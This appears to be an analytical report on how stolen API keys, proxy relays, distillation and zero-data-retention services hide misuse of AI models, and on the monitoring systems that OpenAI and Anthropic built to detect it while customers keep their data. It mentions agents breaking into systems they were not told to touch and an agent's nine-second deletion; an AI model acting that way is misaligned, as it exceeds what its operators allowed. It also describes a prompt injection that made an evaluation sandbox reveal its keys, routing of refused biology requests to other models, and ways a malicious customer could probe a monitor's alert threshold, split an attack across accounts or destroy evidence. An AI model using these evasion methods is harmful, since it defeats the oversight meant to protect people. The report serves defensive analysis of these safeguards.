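Anyone who copies an API key can use it from another computer, and the developer will bill the key's owner. Suppose a hacker copies the key of the claims firm in the earlier example. The hacker's requests then appear to come from an insurance-software company with a payment history and months of ordinary traffic. If the firm has ZDR, it covers the hacker's requests too, because the arrangement applies to the firm's organisation regardless of who sends the requests.

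The developer might still notice that the requests come from an unfamiliar internet address, list tools the firm has never used, or concern network intrusion instead of roofing. But a security tester hired by the firm could produce the same signs. If the firm normally sends 20,000 requests a day, 400 more would raise its traffic by only 2%. A hacker who spread the 400 over ten similar companies' keys would add only 0.2% to each company's traffic. The owners' harmless requests would also dilute any running measure of suspicious activity.

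In spring 2026, GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist wrote a tool that searched public containers, which are packaged copies of software, for keys that people had left inside. Another part of the tool rotated requests among the working keys, so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own.

The targets were European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that served them. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party members and donors. The hacktivist also built a dark-web service where visitors could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

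GTG-50014 covers several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to release it. One affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys. The affiliates also stole AI keys during break-ins and used one victim's key for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit. One of them also kept building an online shop for stolen payment cards.

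These groups can do a lot in three weeks. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes another breach by ShinyHunters affiliates, who extracted more than 2,100 cloud access tokens for over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it worked out that the keys' owners were innocent. One possible clue is that the ShinyHunters affiliates moved unfinished work onto their victims' keys, so the same half-built card shop might have appeared under one account and later under another. GTG-50029's rotation could have left a similar trace, with attacks on the same political party coming from the accounts of several unrelated businesses. A developer could find either pattern by comparing stored text between accounts, but not if the victims had ZDR.

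GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial-technology companies, stole keys from an AI vendor that ran an automated sandbox, an isolated environment for evaluations. The criminal planted instructions in the sandbox that made it reveal its credentials, including working keys for several developers' models. The criminal used them to continue attacking the vendor while also attacking other targets. A follow-on campaign attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days, adapting the same method to each.

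GTG-50020 tried to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed, but they suggest a weakness in programmes that give vetted customers access to less restricted models. Someone who steals a vetted customer's key can use it to pose as that customer, so a stolen key is more useful when the developer relies more on knowing who its customers are. Anthropic reports that other groups have also tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

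Anthropic says that in all these cases the thieves took the keys from its customers' systems and did not breach its own. It therefore could not see the thefts, only what the thieves later did with Claude.

### A reseller that didn't sell Claude

GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

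Anthropic saw none of the conversations that these customers believed they were having with Claude, but it could receive requests from strangers who had bought the customers' logins. A customer who had rarely used Claude might suddenly appear to use it heavily because dozens of people were using the same account.

Resetting a stolen password or key doesn't always end the thief's access. In a similar scheme, criminals offered downloads that often posed as Claude Code or other popular agent software. The downloaded program stayed on the victim's device and sent the criminals each new login, so they would have received a replacement key as soon as the device used it.

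### Chinese AI companies and their customers' requests

Distillation means training one AI model on another's output. It is a common and legitimate technique, but Anthropic forbids other companies from copying Claude this way without permission. Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude in China. Chinese companies usually get around this through proxy services known as "transfer stations", which open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or use stolen API keys.

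Anthropic accuses Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, of silently passing some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic says Moonshot also saved at least some of these exchanges to train its own models. In one ten-day period, according to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

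In a similar case, DeepSeek allegedly checked incoming requests for signs of coding agent harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenCode, then relayed some of these users' requests to Claude. Suppose a programmer sets up an agent in OpenCode, chooses DeepSeek's model, and has their requests relayed this way. Claude decides which command to run, DeepSeek passes the decision on, and the programmer's computer runs the command. The programmer doesn't know that Claude is involved, and Anthropic's account records list someone else as the customer.

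Spreading traffic over many accounts can make each one look unremarkable:

| Company and period | Requests or exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's relayed requests, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Alibaba, its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |

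The averages come from dividing Anthropic's rounded totals, and some accounts were probably much busier than others. The average Moonshot account sent about 56 requests in ten days, not many more than the 40 calls in a single hail claim, so a limit on requests per account would have had to be impractically low to stop it. Alibaba's accounts were much easier to distinguish from ordinary ones by volume, at least at the peak.

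The text of a relayed request can reveal a lot about the person who wrote it, even when the account details are false. A Kimi user, probably affiliated with China's military, supplied footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. An engineer at a large state-owned company revealed internal code and working credentials from several Chinese businesses. DeepSeek relayed requests that exposed credentials for a Russian government database.

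None of these people had agreed to send anything to Anthropic. Their privacy terms were with Moonshot or DeepSeek, but Anthropic would store the text under whatever rules applied to the fraudulent accounts. Relays give a developer sensitive information about people who don't know they are using its model, and hide which company sent it.

Relayed text can also mislead a developer about when something happened. Xiaomi saved conversations between its customers and its own MiMo models, then replayed them to Claude to produce training data. If one of those conversations had involved an insurance claim, Anthropic might have seen what looked like an agent ordering a payment, when a MiMo model had ordered it days earlier. Anthropic found no indication that Xiaomi used Claude's answers to serve its customers, so the replayed conversations were copies of past work and not agents acting through Claude.

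### Counting a campaign by its accounts

The largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured involved more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Jayaprakash (2026), reporting for Reuters, gives the same total but presents it as Anthropic's allegation. Alibaba's operators instructed Claude to write out its reasoning before each answer, and saved the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

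Anthropic had published a much lower figure in June. It told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The campaign may have grown quickly after that, and Anthropic may also have connected more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba as it investigated. The two totals cover overlapping periods, so we can't add them together or use them to calculate the growth.

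Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A developer could correctly link these accounts to the same proxy service but wrongly attribute all their requests to one company. Anthropic says it tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation using them instead of banning them one at a time, and that it made these attributions with high confidence.

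Some companies don't need an account to obtain a model's outputs. Anthropic says that SenseTime used transcripts bought from data vendors, and that these came from people who had used Claude through other companies' apps and routing services. Anthropic would have seen the original conversations but not their sale.

MiniMax allegedly set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built the service to collect training data. That is plausible, but a reseller might also leave out Chinese models because its customers can easily get them elsewhere.

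### Replies and outside checks

The companies have said little in public. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek did not answer a query sent outside office hours. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when it covered the June allegation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Anthropic first accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February, citing 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, and none of them had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

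China's Commerce Ministry has rejected the US government's accusations of large-scale distillation as having no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The ministry was responding to the US government, not to Anthropic's more specific claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed on their customers' requests.

Others have questioned the evidence or Anthropic's motives. Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, told Chen and Zhang that distillation is widely used and accused Anthropic of trying to protect a monopoly. Anthropic later named SenseTime as one of the offenders. In July, researchers also said there was a lack of evidence for separate US claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The September report contains more detail than those critics had,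 including the number of accounts and the methods. But it doesn't include the underlying records, and Anthropic is accusing its competitors.

A Kimi customer whose confidential code went to another company would have a complaint even if Moonshot had never trained on the answers. The objection that distillation is normal is therefore also mostly irrelevant to the relays. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence work, told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses distillation on its own models.

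The Chinese authorities may be able to settle this part of the dispute. China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data they may have sent to Anthropic, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's larger campaign is not the focus. The investigation doesn't prove the allegation, but a regulator, unlike Anthropic, could demand the two companies' server records and check which model answered each customer.

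### Dating apps behind a reseller

A relay can also serve a business that deceives its own customers. GTG-15001, the Chinese studio whose dating apps passed off Claude as real people, got access through resellers in China. The people it deceived had no Anthropic account and no reason to know Anthropic was involved.

The studio divided the deception between people and several AI models. Claude wrote the fake profiles' messages. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for people the studio paid to chat, make video calls and follow users on social media. An image model made the profile pictures. The studio's own software generated fake likes and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

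No single exchange revealed the fraud. Anthropic could see an instruction never to admit to being automated, but the developer of a legitimate role-play app might also tell the model to stay in character.

In this case, the account data may have been more useful than the conversations. Nearly all the accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often shut such accounts down. Those checks can work even if nobody detects the fraud, because a fake account breaks Anthropic's rules whatever its owner uses it for. The checks would have missed the studio if it had registered honestly in a supported country.

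### ZDR as cover

In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help applying for a grant to study a virus. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's staff investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

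The platform disguised its location by sending traffic through computers in the United States. It also reached Claude through a ZDR service, which Anthropic says was meant to hide the content. Anthropic doesn't name the service or say who held the ZDR agreement. If it was a cloud company with terms like Amazon Bedrock's, Anthropic may never have received the scientists' text.

The platform's own engineers seem to have revealed this to Anthropic by accident. They programmed with Claude through unofficial resellers and fake accounts outside the ZDR service, where Anthropic could read what they wrote. They described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's safety blocks. To keep these customers happy, they built a system that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

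Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and notified other AI companies and the authorities. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the engineers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists could still reach Claude through what Anthropic calls "ZDR partners".

The engineers then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. They tested it with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code after the engineers described the problem as excessive refusals. The change also threatened Anthropic's best source of leads, which was blocked requests. One had started the investigation, but Anthropic's classifiers cannot block the riskiest requests if the platform sends them elsewhere.

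Citing its biology cases, Anthropic argues that providing safe access to advanced biological capabilities will require checking users and institutions and retaining some data. This argument supports its own retention rule for its most capable models.

The case shows that someone barred from Claude can reach it through a ZDR service, and that banning accounts doesn't end this access while the service stays open. Anthropic's evidence depended heavily on the engineers' carelessness. If they had used another company's model for programming, Anthropic might have had little evidence beyond one blocked grant application.

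But we can't tell from this case how often ZDR hides misuse. Anthropic lists ZDR abuse among the methods that state-linked researchers "routinely" use, yet only one of its five published biology cases describes it. Scientists also have ordinary reasons to keep unpublished work private. Klein told the New York Times that Anthropic didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't examine the case themselves.

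Stored text would have shown that what looked like one customer was scientists from many institutions, which a check on single requests could easily miss. But Anthropic may not have needed to hold that data itself. The company providing the zero-data-retention (ZDR) service could have looked for the same pattern, if it knew who its customers were and kept suitable records. Vetting the platform more carefully before giving it access might also have worked, without anyone reading the scientists' text.

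Another of the biology cases is arguably a stronger argument for storing text. A reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In about an hour, one of them had Claude draft an entire grant application for work on dangerous viruses. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Anthropic found the account anyway and could reconstruct what this customer had done. Even here, it also used account data, which showed that the operator had logged in through proxies that a group of banned accounts had also used.

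### Checking who is behind an account

Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. This makes large networks of fake accounts more expensive. If a convincing identity cost $20, identities for Moonshot's 5,380 accounts would cost about $108,000. A large AI company could afford that, but a small reseller might not.

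Verification establishes who holds an account but not who is using it. A customer whose key was stolen would pass, and so might a shell company like the one Anthropic links to MiniMax, since it is a real company. Criminals can also defeat the check. GTG-50020 used bots to open accounts at financial exchanges and online marketplaces and to complete the automated identity steps. It also lured people to fake verification pages that passed their details to the real service. Once the victims had completed the real check, GTG-50020 took over the verified session.

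End-user identifiers, such as OpenAI's safety identifier and Anthropic's user profiles, are meant to fill this gap by letting a customer label each person behind its requests. They can also help reveal a stolen key. If the claims firm labels every clerk, a burst of requests with no label, or with labels the firm never issued, would suggest that someone else has its key. But a careful thief who had also copied the firm's software could imitate the labels.

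A dishonest reseller can make up a new user identifier for every request or give a hundred customers the same one. If the identifiers are hashed email addresses, the AI developer can't tell an invented address from a real one. Identifiers therefore work best for honest companies with a few bad users, and poorly for companies that want to hide who their users are.

Regional blocks have a similar weakness, because a user can rent a server or a home internet connection in a permitted country. Moonshot's accounts seemed to be mainly in Singapore and Japan, and the science platform looked American. A Russian group developing software for attack drones used rented servers. The blocks are more useful as grounds for a ban. Anthropic closed two biology researchers' accounts for breaking the regional rules, so it didn't have to prove that their toxin research was dangerous. But the same rules exclude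 scientists with harmless projects.

Stolen keys are the one problem that a developer and its customers can sometimes fix before any misuse begins. Hackers find many keys in public code, mobile apps and containers, and defenders can search the same places. A developer has an advantage because it can recognise its own keys and disable them without guessing whether they work. But it has to act quickly. The ShinyHunters affiliate who searched the 1.8 million apps arranged for verified finds to be sent to a Telegram group in real time.

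Public searches wouldn't have found the keys that GTG-50020 took from the AI vendor's sandbox. Once a thief has such a key, its owner may be better able than the developer to notice, because the owner knows what its own software sent. If the claims firm logged 20,000 requests on a day when the developer billed it for 20,400, it could spot the 400 extra requests without either company reading any prompts.

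## Monitoring systems that leave the data with the customer

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and required 30-day storage of all inputs and outputs, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Many ZDR customers objected, and by September both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced systems that compare requests over time while the customer keeps the text.

### The 30-day rule

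Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Any business can buy Fable, which has extra safeguards, mainly for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available only to approved partners. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* justifies the retention rule by pointing to misuse that can be detected only by looking across many requests, and cites the GTG-1002 espionage and GTG-2002 extortion campaigns. Anthropic caught both groups before the rule existed. The cases are good evidence that stored text helps investigators, but they don't show that ZDR customers were hiding similar campaigns.

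In September, Anthropic gave its customers' own security as another reason. Thieves had used enterprise customers' credentials to access its models, and Anthropic said this was hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

Anthropic's written promises to customers about human access and deletion have weakened since June, though its practice may not have changed. At first, Anthropic said its employees could not open a conversation unless its systems flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing, and that reviewers' software prevented copying and downloading. By October, it gave a flag for "potential harm" only as an example of what could lead to a review, and no longer mentioned the limits on copying. It had also widened the exception to deletion after 30 days from text in a safety investigation to any text its systems had flagged.

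### Why customers objected

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* told companies that the rule overrode their earlier zero-retention agreements. They could keep zero retention on older models but would have to give it up to use the newest ones.

Customers of Amazon Bedrock faced a larger change, because Bedrock had always kept their text away from the companies that made the models. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that without this separation Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) also reported that a user with health data had the necessary US privacy contract with AWS but not with Anthropic, and that Farris worried US authorities could demand European companies' text from Anthropic. That risk wasn't entirely new,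 since AWS is American too, but the rule required a copy of the text to be stored and shared with a second company.

Farris also criticised how AWS introduced the setting. AWS launched it in the same minute as the models and gave customers' security teams no advance notice. AWS recorded changes to it under a different heading in its audit log, so a company's existing alarms for Bedrock would not have gone off if an engineer had turned on data sharing.

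*Zero, with an asterisk*, a commentary on the rule, says Microsoft told its employees the day after the launch not to use Fable 5 for work. That would be striking because Microsoft resells the model, but a single commentary is weak evidence of a company's internal instructions. The commentary also accuses Anthropic of disclosing the rule quietly in a 319-page safety document, although AWS stated the rule in its launch announcement.

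### Where the copies on Bedrock went

AWS and Anthropic gave incompatible accounts from the start of where customers' data went. On launch day, AWS warned customers that after they opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". The next day, Anthropic told Bedrock customers that the retained data stayed in their AWS environment. In mid-June, AWS still said in its documentation that it shared the text with Anthropic.

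AWS then changed its practice to match Anthropic's description. By 1 September, when Fable 5.1 came out, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS* described the newer arrangement, in which AWS keeps and reviews the text itself. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that software checks all Fable traffic and staff may review what it flags.

AWS's documentation doesn't give a date or a reason for the switch. Anthropic may have been describing a plan that AWS hadn't finished carrying out. If so, the earliest customers may have sent text to Anthropic under an arrangement the two companies soon dropped. Either way, by September Anthropic had accepted that another company could hold the text and look for misuse in it.

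### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative on 19 August and presented it as a way to keep offering ZDR. Private Safety Processing works in five steps:

1. OpenAI's existing classifiers check each request and response separately, as they already do for ZDR customers.
2. The text goes into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the text itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
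3. Automated systems read related interactions together and look for patterns, such as repeated attempts to get around safeguards or an agent that carries on after someone tells it to stop.
4. If they find one, the customer receives a full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to take action against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records, and can send OpenAI some of the text if it wants to appeal.

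Suppose the claims agent in the earlier example began breaking into an insurer's network. OpenAI might learn that one of its customers had set off a severe cybersecurity alert, but not which insurer was involved or what the agent had done. An honest security-testing firm could easily set off the same alert. To keep its access, the firm might have to show OpenAI the confidential work that ZDR was meant to protect, so customers' privacy depends partly on how often the system raises false alarms.

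OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Daybreak API projects with ZDR now generally need the system, so at least some customers seem to have access to it. It is unclear from this whether OpenAI published the white paper.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes EFS as a response to customers' complaints. The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped design it. The public beta began in late November, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (23 November 2026).

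EFS puts the text, which Anthropic calls "Sealed Safety Data", in the customer's own cloud storage. An automated monitor scans a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse. The targets Anthropic names are attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and stolen or leaked credentials. When the monitor finds a pattern, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect the case from its storage or through an API, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The team then looks up the conversations and decides what to do.

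"EFS" can refer to several setups, because customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. A customer could leave the data with Anthropic and add only their own key. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* states that the choice of key is permanent and that the key protects only data written after it takes effect. Within about an hour after the customer disables the key, Anthropic can no longer read the protected data.

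Customers also give up some features. With EFS, Anthropic's hosted agent service doesn't run, and Anthropic refuses new batch jobs, which it accepts and stores under ordinary ZDR. Structured outputs, which make the model's answers follow a fixed format, don't work on the most capable models if the customer uses its own key. These limits make it harder for an engineer to accidentally store a copy of the data at Anthropic.

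Storage shouldn't cost much. Suppose the claims firm handles 500 claims a day, and each produces 1.37 million input tokens, as in the earlier example. At four bytes per token, 30 days of text would take up about 82 gigabytes, which would cost roughly $2 a month to store at common cloud prices. Processing each day's text with Fable 5 would cost up to $6,850 at the price Forrester gives, although discounts for repeated text would reduce this considerably.

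Anthropic may still keep some customer text under this system. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic and its cloud partners retain no copies once the text reaches the customer's storage, and that none of their staff can review it. But Anthropic also tells API customers that it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years "even with ZDR". That warning may have been written for the older form of ZDR, or it may cover text that the real-time classifiers flag before the transfer.

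### Who holds the text and who hears about misuse

The table compares Anthropic's June rule with the two newer systems. The EFS entries apply to customers who use their own storage and keys and have turned off human review by Anthropic.

| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company on Bedrock and Google's platform | With the customer, or in OpenAI's planned encrypted storage | In the customer's cloud storage |
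| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company; eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
| Who can read the text | Automated systems and a few approved reviewers | The customer and OpenAI's automated systems | The customer and automated systems run by Anthropic or the cloud company |
| Who gets the alert | Anthropic, or AWS on Bedrock | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The customer |
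| Who can act on it | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer and OpenAI | The customer; Anthropic can cut off access if it learns of the problem |

Anthropic says it sends EFS alerts to customers because many regulated companies told it that any human reviewer had to be one of their own employees. It still sees value in having a person confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms, and banks and law firms already have staff with clearance to read the material.

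### Four kinds of misuse

Whether it's wise to send alerts to the customer depends on who is misusing the model.

**Stolen customer keys.** If someone steals the claims firm's key and uses it for hacking, the firm wants to know. Its staff can replace the key, and they can tell at once whether the requests came from a security tester they hired. Anthropic's reviewers would have to guess. But the firm's staff may respond slowly. If an alert arrives at 9 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the thief has 60 hours, and the ShinyHunters affiliates took over 2,100 access tokens in about 34 hours. A thief who has also broken into the firm's cloud storage might be able to delete the alert. The 30-day rule and Private Safety Processing do better here because the developer can act while the customer's staff are away.

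When a rogue employee misuses an agent, the employer can match an alert to a person and check that person's other activity, while the developer often sees only the company's API key. Both of the newer systems therefore suit this case well, unless the rogue employee is the one who handles the alerts. They may still miss ordinary crime. If an insurance clerk pays claims for storms that never happened, the fraud may fall outside what EFS is meant to detect, because it involves neither a cyberweapon nor a stolen key. Any alert would also go to the software firm that buys access to Claude, not to the insurer, and the firm would have to work out which insurer and which clerk were responsible.

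If the customer is malicious, an alert that goes only to the customer doesn't stop the misuse and may even help it. Suppose a customer runs a 64-step attack and receives a Safety Case. If it can repeat the attack on fresh accounts, it can stop after 32 steps, then after 16 if that triggered an alert or 48 if it didn't, and find the exact step that triggers the monitor in about six tries. It could then redesign the attack to stay below that point. A customer that holds its own keys can also disable them and make the evidence unreadable. Private Safety Processing also alerts the customer, so it can help an offender in the same way, but OpenAI receives its own signal and can close the account. The 30-day rule is strongest in this case because the customer doesn't control the evidence.

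**An agent that misbehaves.** An honest customer wants to stop an agent that breaks into systems it was never told to touch, and Pogorelec lists this as one use of EFS. But the customer couldn't rely on any of the three systems to prevent a sudden accident, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. They are more useful when an agent misbehaves repeatedly or over several hours. The developer also has a strong interest in these alerts, because the fault may be in its model and could affect every other customer.

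### What Anthropic learns when the alert goes elsewhere

Anthropic keeps account data and classifier results under ordinary ZDR, and presumably does the same under EFS. But it may not see the finding EFS is meant to produce, that several harmless-looking requests add up to an attack. Anthropic's September announcement describes alerts that go directly to customers, but mentions no separate signal to its own staff like the one OpenAI receives.

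Anthropic runs the monitor when customers buy Claude directly, as Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, confirmed in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic's computers must therefore handle the result at some point, and it could count alerts without reading any text. On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the monitor and all the data stays in its environment. Anthropic may learn nothing unless the cloud company or the customer tells it.

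Leaving the data with customers could hide a fault in the model. Suppose one agent run in 100,000 ends with Claude breaking into a system, and 200 customers each have 10,000 runs a month. Claude would break into about 20 systems a month, spread over about 19 customers. Nearly all of those customers would see a single strange event and might blame their own setup. A developer that received only the category of each alert would see about 20 similar events and have good reason to investigate.

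Anthropic also needs feedback to improve the monitor. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't train models or classifiers on EFS data. Customers know which alerts were false, and Anthropic can't measure the false-alarm rate unless they report back. A monthly count of confirmed and dismissed alerts from each customer would solve much of this problem and reveal very little about the customer's work.

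### Patterns across separate customers

Anthropic wants EFS to detect misuse "across time and accounts". This could work for several accounts at one bank, since the bank's storage holds all the text, but it would be much harder when the accounts belong to different companies. GTG-50029 rotated its attacks among keys stolen from several businesses, and each business's storage would have held only part of the campaign. As in the earlier calculation with two unlinked accounts, each part could have looked innocent on its own.

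A monitor with access to every customer's storage could compare the text directly, but many customers would object if their records were used to investigate other companies. It could instead compare embeddings, as Brown and colleagues' monitor did. Embeddings reveal less than the text, but people can sometimes reconstruct part of the text from them, so a bank might reasonably treat them as confidential too.

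OpenAI's signals offer a cruder way to link customers. If ten unrelated companies produced severe cyber alerts within an hour, OpenAI could suspect that one attacker was using all ten keys and check the accounts' internet addresses. This works only if each company's share of the attack is suspicious enough to trigger an alert, so an attacker could evade it by staying below the threshold at every company.

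A developer could also search every customer's storage for signs of a campaign it has already studied, much as antivirus software looks for known viruses. That would probably have helped against a group like GTG-50020, which adapted the same method to about 30 AI companies. It wouldn't help with the first campaign of a new kind.

Even if one developer solves all this, customers would still be split between platforms. AWS might be able to compare its Bedrock customers with each other, but Anthropic would see only its direct customers, and Google only those on its own platform. An attacker with stolen keys for all three could divide the work so that no company could monitor more than a third of it.

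### Vetting the customer

The main weakness of leaving data with customers is that a customer may be malicious. Vetting customers before monitoring starts could reduce that risk. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page asks organisations to apply so that Anthropic can confirm they are eligible. If a customer qualifies for EFS, AWS grants them ZDR for the Bedrock models that normally require retention. In October, AWS told customers that Anthropic managed eligibility, but by November it was sending them to AWS staff.

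Vetting and customer alerts make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Carefully checking who owns a company, what it does and who its users are could exclude many malicious customers. Vetting can't prevent a stolen API key or an agent's mistakes, but in those cases an honest customer will usually want to act on an alert. The combination is fairly convincing for a large bank that uses Claude internally, because regulators already supervise the bank and it has a security team on duty at all hours.

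Resellers are much harder to vet, because an honest company can have dishonest customers. In the biology case, scientists reached Claude through an intermediary ZDR service. Anthropic limits its temporary ZDR option to customers' own internal business applications, which should prevent this kind of access. However, it also lets the makers of some products built on Claude extend the option to their business customers, and it plans to include more products. Each of these companies would need to vet its own customers about as well as Anthropic does.

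A customer's good reputation can also lead a monitor to underestimate risk. If vetting lowered the starting odds in the earlier calculation a hundredfold, fourteen suspicious requests would leave only a 1.6% probability that the customer was malicious, instead of 62%. That adjustment is right for requests from the customer's own staff, but it would be a serious mistake if someone had stolen the API key. A monitor should therefore separately estimate the probability that someone else is using the account.

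### How a company could prove its promises

A customer who holds the encryption key still has to let the monitor read the text, because software can't ordinarily find patterns in encrypted conversations. The customer must also trust the developer not to let its staff read the text. Confidential computing could replace part of that trust with evidence. It uses processors that keep a program's memory encrypted, so even the people who run the computer can't read it. Intel, AMD and Nvidia make processors with this feature.

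The evidence comes from a procedure called remote attestation:

1. The developer lets the customer or an independent auditor inspect the monitoring program, and they record its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The processor loads the program into protected memory and calculates the hash itself.
3. The processor signs the hash, along with a fresh random number from the customer, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
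4. The customer's key service checks the signature, the random number and the hash. If all three are correct, it releases the decryption key to that program and nothing else.
5. The program reads the text in protected memory and sends out only the alert.

If the developer changes one line of the program to copy conversations, the hash changes and the customer's service withholds the key. The random number stops the developer from reusing an old signature.

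The customer still has to know that the approved program is harmless. An auditor would need to check what the program can send out, which is difficult if it contains a large AI model. Keeping alerts short makes the check easier. An alert that contains one of 20 categories and one of five severity levels has 100 possible values, so it carries less than seven bits of information. A dishonest program could leak no more than about 830 bytes through the contents of 1,000 such alerts, although it could leak somewhat more through their timing.

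Attesting the monitor doesn't prove that the developer kept no other copy. The prompt passes through the developer's servers on its way to the model, and a dishonest developer could copy it there. To rule this out, the developer would have to run the model itself in protected memory and attest that system too. Researchers have also extracted secrets from several generations of the processors that provide this protection, often with physical access to the machine.

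Attestation could also protect the developer. If a cloud company or a customer runs the monitor, a developer such as Anthropic could require proof that nobody has disabled or weakened it. The developer could also keep a hash of each conversation and check later that the customer hadn't altered or deleted the stored records. This would make it much harder for a malicious customer to tamper with the evidence, provided the developer also received a signal when the monitor found something.

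OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements of their systems describe who has access and who holds the keys, but do not mention confidential computing or remote attestation. Customers have to rely on contracts, audits and access logs to check those claims. These are normal forms of assurance for banks, but they depend more on the developer's honesty than a signed hash does.

### Detection results

Neither company's announcement of its system includes a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a count of the misuse found in testing, and neither does Pogorelec's report on the EFS beta. The customers Anthropic quotes praise EFS's control of data, and several helped design the system. Their statements are good evidence that EFS meets the needs of regulated businesses, but almost no evidence about whether it catches attackers.

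The closest evidence comes from experiments by Brown and colleagues, in which linking conversations helped a monitor catch more campaigns. But their monitor could compare all users, while EFS and Private Safety Processing may be able to compare only a single customer's accounts. The experiments therefore can't show how much either system adds to the classifiers that ZDR customers already have.

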